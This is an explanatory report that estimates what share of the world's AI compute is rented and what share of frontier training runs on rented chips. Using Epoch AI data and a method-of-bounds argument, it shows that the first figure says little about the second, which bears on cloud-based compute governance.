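# How Much AI Compute Is Rented, and How Much Frontier Training Runs on It

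## What are the two shares, and why does the difference matter?

Companies build and run AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, which they can buy outright or rent from a cloud company. Two figures describe how common renting is. The first is the share of the world's AI computing power that customers rent. The second is the share of the largest training runs, such as those for OpenAI's GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4, that took place on rented chips. The two shares may be very different, but they sound alike and are easy to confuse.

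### Chips, clusters and runs

The chips are generally called accelerators. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide written for the US Congress, describes as able to perform many calculations at once. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. Because these chips differ in speed, the research group Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the world had around 20 million H100e of AI computing power at about the end of 2025.

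A cluster is a set of accelerators wired together so that they can work on one job. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) described frontier clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators, which had to be in the same place for a large training run. Sites have since grown much larger. The Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, and Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $35 billion.

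Developers use clusters mainly for training and inference. In training, a model learns patterns from a very large body of text, images or other data. Inference is the use of the trained model, for instance to answer a question. Developers also run many experiments, which use more computing power than outsiders tend to assume. Epoch AI separates the final training run, which produced the version a company released, from the "derisking runs" that prepare for it. It estimates that only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024 went to final runs.

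All of this work can happen on the same machines. The cloud company CoreWeave advertises in its *2025 Annual Report* that customers can move capacity between training and inference as their needs change. A count of chips therefore does not show how much training they do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each leading developer's computing capacity, but its estimates combine research, training and inference.

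### What renting means

Customers usually rent compute to avoid the upfront cost of building their own. In this arrangement, called infrastructure as a service, the cloud company owns, powers and cools the chips, while the customer connects remotely and decides what to run. Paying to send questions to a finished model is a different service, which Heim and colleagues exclude from their account of compute providers.

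Large customers usually rent compute under long contracts rather than by the hour. CoreWeave does sell pay-as-you-go access, but most of its customers sign for a fixed amount of capacity over several years on "take-or-pay" terms, which means they owe the money whether or not they use the chips. At the end of 2025, its committed contracts averaged about five years in length, and it had $60.7 billion of contracted business still to deliver, compared with revenue of $5.1 billion for that year. A developer with a contract like this can plan around a cluster almost as if it owned one, but CoreWeave still has physical control of the machines.

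Rented capacity here means chips that a developer pays an unaffiliated company to use. In-house capacity means chips that the developer or its parent company controls. Two companies are unaffiliated if neither controls the other and no common parent controls both.

Under this definition, whether compute counts as rented depends on the relationship between its user and its owner, not on the type of chip or the building that houses it. A Google TPU is in-house capacity when Google DeepMind trains a Gemini model on it, but rented capacity when Anthropic pays Google to use it. Tables of chip ownership alone can't show how much compute is rented, because Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company rather than the lab. Google's total therefore combines chips for DeepMind, Google's other products and outside customers.

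Real contracts can be hard to fit to the definition. For example, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that under its "Anthropic Direct" plan, Anthropic will in effect set up its own data centers, but by leasing computing power from partners who manage the sites.

### Why anyone asks

The question comes from proposals to regulate AI through the companies that supply the computing power. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers could keep records of large customers, verify what they are doing and, in some cases, enforce the rules, much as banks check their customers' identities and block illicit payments. For example, a provider could cut off a developer without a licence. Providers already hold billing records and basic technical data, from which they could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing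 it has used, and there are far fewer such providers than banks. But a cloud company can refuse service only to its own customers. If a developer trains on a cluster it owns, a licensing rule that only cloud companies enforce cannot stop the run. Heim and colleagues therefore want their scheme to cover large owners who supply only themselves, so that a technology company cannot escape by labelling its use "internal". Whether an actual rule does this depends on its wording. For a rule that binds only cloud companies, the relevant figure is the share of frontier training done on rented chips.

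### What makes a run "frontier"

People usually use "frontier models" to mean the most capable models at a given time, and USCC defines them in roughly those words. Models are hard to count under that definition, so researchers and legislators have mostly used the amount of computing that went into training instead. They express it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

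An example from Epoch AI's database shows how to estimate the FLOP of a training run. Meta used about 1.72 million GPU-hours to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Each GPU had a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI assumes that Meta got 40% of the peak in practice. Multiplying these figures together, with 3,600 seconds to the hour, gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A second method, which needs no hardware data, multiplies six operations by the number of parameters (the numbers the model learns) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. With 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within 10% of the first estimate.

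Three definitions of "frontier" are in use, and all of them build on such figures:

- **Top five at release.** Epoch AI flags a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute on the day it came out. Of the 3,731 models in the database, 138 carry the flag. A separate page, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, puts the line at the top ten instead.
- **More than 10^25 FLOP.** This is the European Union's line. Under *Article 51*, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, a general-purpose model above it is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings it into the category of models with systemic risk.
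- **More than 10^26 operations.** California's line is ten times higher. The state's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy, also adds in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

The choice of threshold greatly changes how many models count. Epoch AI has listed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from 2025. Of the 25 for which it gives a numerical estimate, only two exceed 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI labels speculative. GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25, is above the European threshold but well below the Californian one.

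Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated as training runs grow. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest run with a public estimate by July 2026, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 24 times as much as GPT-4. A run of GPT-4's size would still meet the European threshold, though it is now far from the frontier.

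A top-five rule avoids this weakness because its threshold rises with the largest models. But ranking runs requires knowing their size, and developers often publish too little to determine it. When Epoch AI has to infer training compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which could easily move a model in or out of the top five.

A frontier training run is the run or runs that produce a model among the largest of its time. Any count of frontier runs has to state its threshold. The experiments that precede a frontier run do not count, however much computing they used.

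### The two shares

The aggregate rented share, A, is the fraction of all operating AI compute that is rented capacity:

A = rented H100e ÷ all operating H100e

The frontier rented share, F, is the fraction of frontier training that took place on rented capacity:

F = frontier training on rented chips ÷ all frontier training

A describes a stock of chips on a given date, whatever they are doing, while F describes a set of training runs over some period. F can count every run equally or weight runs by FLOP, so that a run with ten times the computing counts ten times as much.

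A toy example shows how much A and F can differ. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute. Four frontier developers use 5 units each, and each makes one training run of the same size. Everyone else uses the remaining 80 units.

| | Three developers own, one rents | Three developers rent, one owns |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers' units on rent | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Everyone else's units on rent | 70 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
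| A | 75 of 100 = 75% | 25 of 100 = 25% |
| F | 1 of 4 runs = 25% | 3 of 4 runs = 75% |

In the left-hand world, a regulator who mistook A for F would expect cloud companies to be able to police three-quarters of frontier training, when they could police only one of the four runs. In the right-hand world, the same regulator might drop the idea as hopeless, although it would have covered three of the four runs. Because the error can go either way, a rule of thumb such as "treat A as an upper limit on F" isn't safe.

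Weighting by FLOP can change F again. If the one developer that rents in the left-hand world uses its 5 units for a training run three times as long as each of the others, its run uses as much FLOP as the other three combined. F then rises from 25% to 50%, while A stays at 75% because the same chips are rented.

A and F differ in the example because of the 80 units that the frontier count leaves out, and in the real world that remainder is large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only around 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, including both training and serving its users. Hyperscalers, the largest data-center companies, hold much of the rest. Some of them rent chips to customers of every kind, and some, especially Google and Meta, use a lot of their own chips to choose advertisements and recommend content. Epoch AI says that it does not know which of the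 hyperscalers' uses is the largest. A retailer raises A when it rents GPUs for a customer-service chatbot, and Meta lowers A when it adds chips of its own to its advertising system, but neither changes F.

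## What can the share of all compute tell us about frontier runs?

The larger the share of AI compute that frontier runs use, the more A narrows the possible range of F. The available estimates suggest that frontier runs use only a few per cent, and at that share A barely narrows that range.

### The limits that A places on F

Call this fraction s, and let G be the rented share of all other AI compute, which includes inference, experiments, advertising systems and smaller models. Then:

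A = sF + (1 − s)G

The equation holds by definition, because every rented chip belongs either to a frontier run or to the remainder, and the two parts add up to the total. Every term has to be in the same unit, chip-time, which is the number of H100e multiplied by how long they spend on a job. A is then an average over a period, and F weights each run by its chip-time. Weighting by FLOP instead gives nearly the same F, unless developers get much more or much less out of rented chips than out of their own.

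Suppose a regulator knows A and s but not G. G cannot be lower than 0 or higher than 1, and these two extremes fix the limits of F. If G is 0, all the rented compute is in frontier runs, and F = A/s. If G is 1, customers rent everything outside the frontier runs, which leaves F = (A − (1 − s))/s. Since F is a share, it must also lie between 0 and 1. Therefore:

max(0, (A − (1 − s))/s) ≤ F ≤ min(1, A/s)

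If A is 60%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and s is 3%, then customers rent 60 of every 100 units of compute and frontier runs use 3. Those 3 could all be among the 60 rented units or all among the 40 in-house ones, so F could be anything from 0 to 100%. If s is instead 50%, frontier runs use 50 units. Only 40 units are in-house, so at least 10 of the 50 must be rented. F is therefore at least 20% and could still be 100%.

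In general, the lower limit on F rises above zero only when A is greater than 1 − s, and the upper limit falls below 100% only when A is less than s. If s is 3%, A would have to be above 97% or below 3% to rule out any value of F. Better data on A would not help, since a regulator who knew that A was exactly 60% would know no more about F than one who knew only that A was between 40% and 80%.

Social scientists call this the method of bounds. They developed it for ecological inference, which means working out how individuals behave from group totals. For example, election returns show how many votes each candidate won in a precinct, and a census shows how many Black and white people live there, but neither shows how each group voted. Duncan and Davis published limits for such cases in 1953. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) attributes their "sharp bounds"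 to the accounting identity, which is the equivalent of the equation above. "Sharp" means that the totals alone cannot yield a narrower range.

Later methods get a narrower answer by adding an assumption. For example, the neighborhood model of Freedman and colleagues (1991) assumes that groups living in the same neighborhood behave alike. For AI compute, this would mean that the rented share is the same for frontier runs as for everything else (F = G = A), which assumes the answer we are looking for. Regression methods don't work here either, because they compare many precincts and the world's AI compute is a single total.

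### Where a gap between F and A comes from

F and A can differ for two reasons. Frontier developers may rent more or less than other users of AI compute do. A developer may also train on different chips from those it uses for the rest of its work. To separate the two effects, give each user i of AI compute four numbers:

- w_i is its share of all AI compute.
- p_i is its share of all frontier training.
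- a_i is the fraction of its own compute that it rents.
- f_i is the fraction of its frontier training that it does on rented chips.

A is the sum of w_i × a_i over all users, and F is the sum of p_i × f_i. The difference splits exactly into two sums:

F − A = Σ (p_i − w_i) a_i + Σ p_i (f_i − a_i)

The composition term, the sum containing (p_i − w_i), measures the effect of moving from all users of compute to frontier developers only, with each user's overall rate of renting held fixed. The within-developer term, the sum containing (f_i − a_i), is zero if every developer rents for its frontier runs at the same rate as for its other work.

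In the toy example, each frontier developer has 5% of the compute and 25% of the frontier training, so its weight rises by 20 percentage points. Everyone else's combined weight falls from 80% to zero. The table gives each group's contribution in percentage points.

| | Three developers own, one rents | Three developers rent, one owns |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers that rent | +20 | +60 |
| Frontier developers that own | 0 | 0 |
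| Everyone else | −70 | −10 |
| Composition term | −50 | +50 |
| Within-developer term | 0 | 0 |
| F − A | −50 | +50 |

The whole gap comes from composition, because each developer in the example either rents all its chips or owns them all. A small change brings in the within-developer term. Suppose the one renter in the left-hand world owns 1 of its 5 units and does its training run there, while its rented units serve customers. A falls only from 75% to 74%, but F falls from 25% to zero. The composition term is now −54 points and the within-developer term is −20.

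The within-developer term is zero for a company that rents all its compute, which was nearly the case for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI found that OpenAI did not own significant amounts of AI compute that year, so practically all of its training took place on rented chips, whatever fraction of its fleet the final runs used. Meta owns most of its chips, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that it signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025. We can't tell from Meta's overall rental share whether it trains its largest models on owned or rented chips.

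### How much compute one frontier run takes

One way to estimate s is to compare a very large run with all the computation the world's AI chips could do in a year. Roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI allows three months for installation, which leaves about 16 million in operation at that point.

H100e is a measure of 8-bit speed, while developers have usually trained large models at 16-bit precision, at which an H100 is about half as fast. Its 16-bit peak is 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, the figure that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use for the H800, a version of the chip with the same peak speed. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak, a year of world capacity comes to:

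16 million × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^29 FLOP

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be about 0.25% of that. The run is equivalent to about 40,000 H100s working for a year.

The share depends on the assumptions, but it stays small. If installation takes two quarters, only 12 million H100e were operating, and the share rises to about 0.33%. The stock roughly tripled during 2025, so its average over the year was closer to 10 million than 16 million, and using that average gives a share of 0.4%. If the run achieved only 20% of peak speed, it needed twice the chip-time, which raises its share of the original 16 million to 0.5%. With all three adjustments together, the share is only about 1%.

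The largest data center in December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size each month at 16-bit precision, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Grok 4's training run was about 24 times the size of GPT-4's, so a run of that size would have occupied the whole site for about a month.

Some runs in 2026 were probably larger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times figure, based on Epoch AI's estimates, of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The reported hardware is consistent with this figure. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Grace Blackwell chips. Each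 chip has roughly the computing power of 2.5 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 of them would reach 10^27 FLOP in just under four months. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a higher figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, "probably" for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but this is an outsider's guess and deserves less weight.

These runs still use a small share of the world's compute, because the stock of chips has grown as well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth held through 2026, the operating stock averaged around 27 million H100e over the year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 0.3% of the year's capacity, and one of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP about 0.4%.

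Developers have good reason not to put their whole fleets into one run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Epoch AI's Josh You, who estimated that when OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, a 10^27 run would have required at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. OpenAI would likely have had to commit about half its chips for three months, which Josh You called "pretty irresponsible", since it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI's fleet has grown so much since then that Astra could be larger than any of its earlier runs while still leaving enough chips for its other work. The 100,000 Blackwell chips equal only about a seventh of the 1.7 million H100e that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

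### How much all the frontier runs take

A single run is not the whole of s, which covers every frontier run in the period. A second estimate works down from the developers' total compute:

s ≈ leading labs' share of world compute × part spent on research and development × part of that spent on final runs

Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, which puts the labs' share at 38% of the 16 million in operation. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025. If the other labs resemble it, the middle factor, R&D's share of the labs' compute, is about 50%. The best evidence for the share of R&D compute that goes to final runs is Denain and Wu's comparison of three companies.

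Denain and Wu took advantage of two stock-market listings. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on compute for R&D. Both had also published most of their models, which allowed an outside estimate of the final runs. Because developers pay for training some months before they release a model, Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with the models that came out one quarter later. They then converted each model's training FLOP into money:

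cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% utilisation for most training and a cost of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They drew 50,000 random combinations from their ranges to see how uncertain the results were.

The figure for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, which is based on press reports of the company's spending. Those reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, the last being one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion for 2024 and total R&D compute at $5 billion. For GPT-4.5, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days.

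| | R&D compute spending in the year studied | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

All three companies spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final runs, although they differ greatly in size and operate in different countries. The exact shares are less certain. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending was for one video model, Hailuo 02, and estimates for that model range from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but this is too low because the R&D total still includes the money spent developing them. Z.ai's disclosed figure includes only what it paid outside compute services, so any R&D on its own hardware would make its true share smaller than 12.3%. The OpenAI figures come from documents shown to investors in September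 2024 and include a projection for the last quarter of that year.

OpenAI is also the only leading lab of the three. A company that follows the leaders might need fewer experiments, because it can copy what already works, and so devote a larger part of its R&D to final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three cases too few to show whether it holds. If the pattern is real, the figure for MiniMax is too high to use as an estimate for a frontier developer.

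With OpenAI's figures, the formula gives 38% × 50% × 9.6%, so s is about 2%. Using MiniMax's 22.6% for the last factor raises it to about 4%. For a deliberately high estimate, suppose the labs have half of the world's compute, spend 74% of it on R&D, as OpenAI did in 2024, and use MiniMax's share of that for final runs. Then s is still only about 8%. The 3% in the earlier example is therefore a reasonable round figure, though it depends heavily on one company's accounts for one year.

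Including the final runs of smaller models such as GPT-4o mini raises the 2% estimate only slightly for OpenAI in 2024, because GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the total for final runs. It cost about $390 million at the midpoints of Epoch AI's assumptions. The two methods are also consistent. Eight runs of Grok 4's size in a year would take up 2% of world capacity at 40% utilisation, and four would do so at 20%. Four to eight such runs a year is plausible for five developers.

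Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending, not FLOP. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail or wait for one another, so final runs probably account for a larger share of R&D FLOP than of R&D spending. Spending is still the better measure for estimating s, because A includes idle chips and customers pay for GPU-hours even when the GPU does no useful work.

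### Reinforcement learning blurs the final run

Both estimates assume that a model has an identifiable final run. That was a fair assumption when nearly all the computing went into pre-training, the long first stage of learning from text. Developers now add large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to favor the attempts that an automatic check or another model scores well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, so counting only pre-training would miss part of what produced it.

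FLOP counts are also a poor guide to how much chip-time reinforcement learning takes. Much of the work is generating attempts, which is inference, and inference uses a smaller share of a chip's peak speed than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If half of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run is reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the other half is pre-training at 40%, the run needs two and a half times the chip-time of one at 40% throughout. Its share of a year's world capacity then rises from 0.25% to about 0.6%.

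How much reinforcement learning a model received is often unknown. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, the o-series, Epoch AI could only assume that reinforcement learning used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model. The headline numbers for Astra have a similar gap. Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, said that the company used the 100,000 GPUs for pre-training at its Stargate data center in Texas (吕, 2026, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*). The later stages may have run on different machines. If a developer pre-trains on a rented cluster and does reinforcement learning on its own chips, or the reverse, then f_i for that model is between 0 and 100%, and its value depends on how one measures the two stages.

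A run may not have a clear end either. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* raises the possibility that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5's base model further for GPT-5.6. One could count this as one long run or as two. Denain and Wu avoid one form of double counting by including a base model's compute only once, even if the company also released a fine-tuned version.

We can avoid these boundary problems by defining frontier activity much more broadly. The table shows the range of F for three values of A, first for final runs and then for broader definitions. The last row is a hypothetical case for comparison.

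| What counts as frontier activity | s | F if A = 30% | F if A = 60% | F if A = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 3% | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| All R&D at the five labs | 19% | 0–100% | 0–100% | 47–100% |
| Everything the five labs do, including inference | 38% | 0–79% | 0–100% | 74–100% |
| Half of all AI compute | 50% | 0–60% | 20–100% | 80–100% |

Even if F counted every chip at the five labs, an A of 60% would be consistent with any F from 0% to 100%. A very high A would begin to narrow that range under the broader definitions, but F would then describe the labs' computing in general, including the chips used to answer customers' questions.

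The labs' share of world compute may well grow. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster each year than the total, which would bring them to about 80% within five years. If they still spent half of their compute on R&D and a tenth of that on final runs, s would be only 4%. An A of 60% rules out values of F only if s exceeds 40%, and even with 80% of the world's compute, the two companies would have to devote more than half of it to final runs to reach that level.

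## How much of the world's AI compute is rented?

No one publishes a figure for A, the share of all operating AI compute that customers rent. The best starting point is an estimate of who owns the world's AI chips. Working out roughly how much each owner rents to others puts A somewhere between one third and two thirds.

### Who owns the chips

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners dataset. Google had about 5 million H100e, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts at roughly 25% of the total. Meta had about 2.3 million, a little over 10%, and Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

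Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates how many each chipmaker sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers, according to its *Methodology*. Chips that a cloud company designs for itself are easy to assign. Epoch AI attributes every TPU sold through 2025 to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's AI compute, are harder to assign because Nvidia doesn't disclose how much each customer bought.

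Nvidia told investors that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data-center revenue in most quarters of 2025. Epoch AI takes these to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and uses analysts' estimates to divide the half among them. For example, the analysts estimate that Microsoft accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024. Data-center products made up about 88% of Nvidia's total revenue, and Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers bought only those products, which gives Microsoft about 21% of data-center revenue.

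Most of the analysts' figures date from 2024 or early 2025, so Epoch AI checked them against the hyperscalers' capital spending. The analysts gave Meta 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. If that share had held in 2025, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was building rapidly for AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

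It also adjusts for price. Hyperscalers seem to pay 5% to 10% less for servers than smaller clouds do, so each dollar buys them more chips. If hyperscalers make up half the market and get a discount of d, they get (1 − 0.5d) ÷ (1 − d) times as many chips as their share of revenue implies, which is 3% to 6% more.

CoreWeave publishes enough about its data centers for a separate estimate. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity, or about 1,470 watts per GPU. Epoch AI used that figure, and higher ones for Nvidia's newer chips, to estimate that the 850 megawatts CoreWeave reported at the end of 2025 could power about 497,000 GPUs, equal to 781,000 H100e. At typical rental prices, these would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

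The hyperscalers' 71% share is less certain than it sounds. Epoch AI put the five companies' share at about two-thirds in a newsletter about the same dataset. The dataset also omits chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, although Epoch AI notes that both make far fewer than Google and Amazon do.

### Why 71% is not the rented share

Reading the 71% as a rented share would count the many chips that hyperscalers keep for their own AI labs and products.

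Meta had no cloud business at the end of 2025, so it rented out none of its 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Meta's AI lab used about half of the company's operating chips, and that Meta used the other half mostly to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks.

The 71% also leaves out a great deal of rented compute, because the five don't include neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which rent out nearly everything they own. The errors run in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

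Google is harder to classify because it is both the largest owner of AI compute and a major cloud company. Epoch AI cites a press report that Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent, Alphabet, expected around half of Google's computing capacity to go to Google Cloud in 2025. In February 2026, Alphabet told investors that "just over half" of its machine-learning compute would go to Google Cloud in 2026.

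That doesn't mean customers rent half of Google's chips, because Google Cloud also sells access to Google's own Gemini models. Businesses buy this access through subscriptions or an API, which lets their software send questions to the model. The chips that run Gemini count as in-house capacity because these customers are paying to use a finished model, not renting compute.

Epoch AI estimates that 20% to 60% of the cloud half goes to Gemini, with a median of 35%. The cloud half of Google's operating chips is about 1.7 million H100e. Anthropic probably had less than 1 million H100e for all its inference, and Epoch AI believes Google sells less AI to businesses than either Anthropic or OpenAI. Gemini's business customers are therefore unlikely to have needed as much as 1 million H100e.

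Customers would then rent 65% of the cloud half, or about a third of Google's fleet. A low estimate is 18% of the fleet, which assumes that cloud gets 45% of the fleet and Gemini uses 60% of that share. A high estimate is 44%, which assumes 55% and 20%.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud, and sells access to its own customers. OpenAI did not pay for that compute in 2025, so we count it as Microsoft's in-house use. Anthropic does pay for the chips that run its Claude models on other companies' clouds, so we count those as rented. Counting business use of Gemini and of OpenAI's models on Azure as rented would raise A by up to about six percentage points.

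### Neoclouds, unnamed owners and chips rented twice

About 3.4 million H100e, or 17% of the total, belong to owners other than the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, SpaceXAI and Chinese companies. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of these chips, but it thinks neoclouds, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of them.

Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data-center revenue to "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments outside the United States support to strengthen their countries' AI capabilities. Most of these projects seem to belong to companies, many of them neoclouds, so adding the 15% to the neocloud total would count some of them twice.

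Some of the unnamed owners certainly use their chips themselves. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025, and national laboratories run large GPU clusters for scientific work. Smuggled chips are a bigger unknown. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. It assumes that none of these came from the fleets of the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or SpaceXAI. On that assumption, smuggled chips fall under the unnamed owners and could make up almost half of those owners' chips.

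Rental chains create a different problem, double counting. Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out that Microsoft rents some of its compute from neoclouds and then rents it out to its own customers. If we added up the capacity that every cloud company offers, we would count this compute once at the neocloud and again at Microsoft.

Epoch AI infers that Microsoft was almost certainly the customer that provided 45% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026. If Microsoft also rented 45% of CoreWeave's deployed fleet, it would have rented about 350,000 H100e, or 2% of the world's operating compute. We don't know how much of this Microsoft then rented out to others.

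Counting chips by owner avoids double counting. CoreWeave's chips appear once, under CoreWeave, and they count as rented whether Microsoft uses them for its own products or rents them to its customers. The same goes for Nvidia's cloud service, which reportedly runs on capacity from Oracle and neoclouds.

### A low and a high estimate

The table starts from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and gives each group of owners a low and a high rented share. The shares for Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Chinese companies and the unnamed owners are assumptions.

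| Owner | Millions of H100e sold | Rented, low | Rented, high | Basis for the rented share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 6.9 | 50% | 85% | Assumption |
| Google | 5.0 | 18% | 44% | Alphabet's cloud split and Epoch AI's range for Gemini |
| Meta | 2.3 | 0% | 0% | No cloud business in 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 100% | 100% | Its business is renting out chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 0% | 0% | Used its own chips in 2025 |
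| Chinese companies | 1.0 | 10% | 50% | Assumption, with almost no data |
| Unnamed owners | 3.4 | 40% | 85% | Assumption: neoclouds may own most |
| **Total** | **20.0** | **6.7 million (33%)** | **12.3 million (62%)** | |

Given how rough the inputs are, "one third to two thirds" is a fair way to state the result.

The assumption about Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matters most because it accounts for 12 of the 28 percentage points between the two totals. We can check the low figure against how much compute their two best-known customers used. Even if OpenAI had used CoreWeave's entire deployed fleet, which it did not, it would still have needed almost 1 million H100e from elsewhere, mainly from Microsoft and Oracle. Anthropic probably used at least 500,000 H100e of Amazon's Trainium chips. Together that is about 1.5 million H100e, more than a quarter of the roughly 5.5 million that the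 three cloud companies had in operation.

They have many other customers, and Oracle uses its AI chips mainly for cloud services. Microsoft and Amazon have their own AI labs, but these appear much less advanced than Google's or Meta's and presumably use much less compute. Half is therefore a cautious low estimate. Lowering it to 40% would bring A down to 30%.

The high figure of 85% leaves about 800,000 operating H100e for everything the three companies do for themselves. OpenAI's models on Azure could take up half of that, so a figure much above 85% is hard to believe.

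Errors in the ownership data matter less. If the hyperscalers own 67% of the chips instead of 71%, and the difference belongs to unnamed owners, A rises by about one point at most. The data could also understate China's share. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, according to customs records, about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up there. Moving another 5% of the world's chips from the unnamed owners to China would lower both estimates by less than two points.

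### From chips sold to chips operating

The table counts chips sold, but A is a share of the roughly 16 million H100e in operation. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not be in use until months later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also doesn't subtract retired chips, although sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total.

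Counting only running chips would change the shares in the table, because owners differ in the fraction of their chips they have running. Epoch AI's median estimates are 69% for Google and 74% for Meta, whose fleets were growing quickly, while CoreWeave had deployed about 92% of the chips it owned. Using the Google and Meta figures, and spreading the rest of the 16 million evenly over the other owners, moves the range for A from 33–62% to 35–63%.

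We can also set a floor without guessing how cloud companies divide their chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e and Anthropic about 1.19 million, and both rented nearly all of it. Together they used 2.9 million of the 16 million H100e in operation, so A was at least about 18%. If chips took longer to install and only 12 million H100e were in operation, the floor would be 24%.

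These two customers would account for more than half of all rented AI compute at the low end of the range for A, and a little under 30% at the high end.

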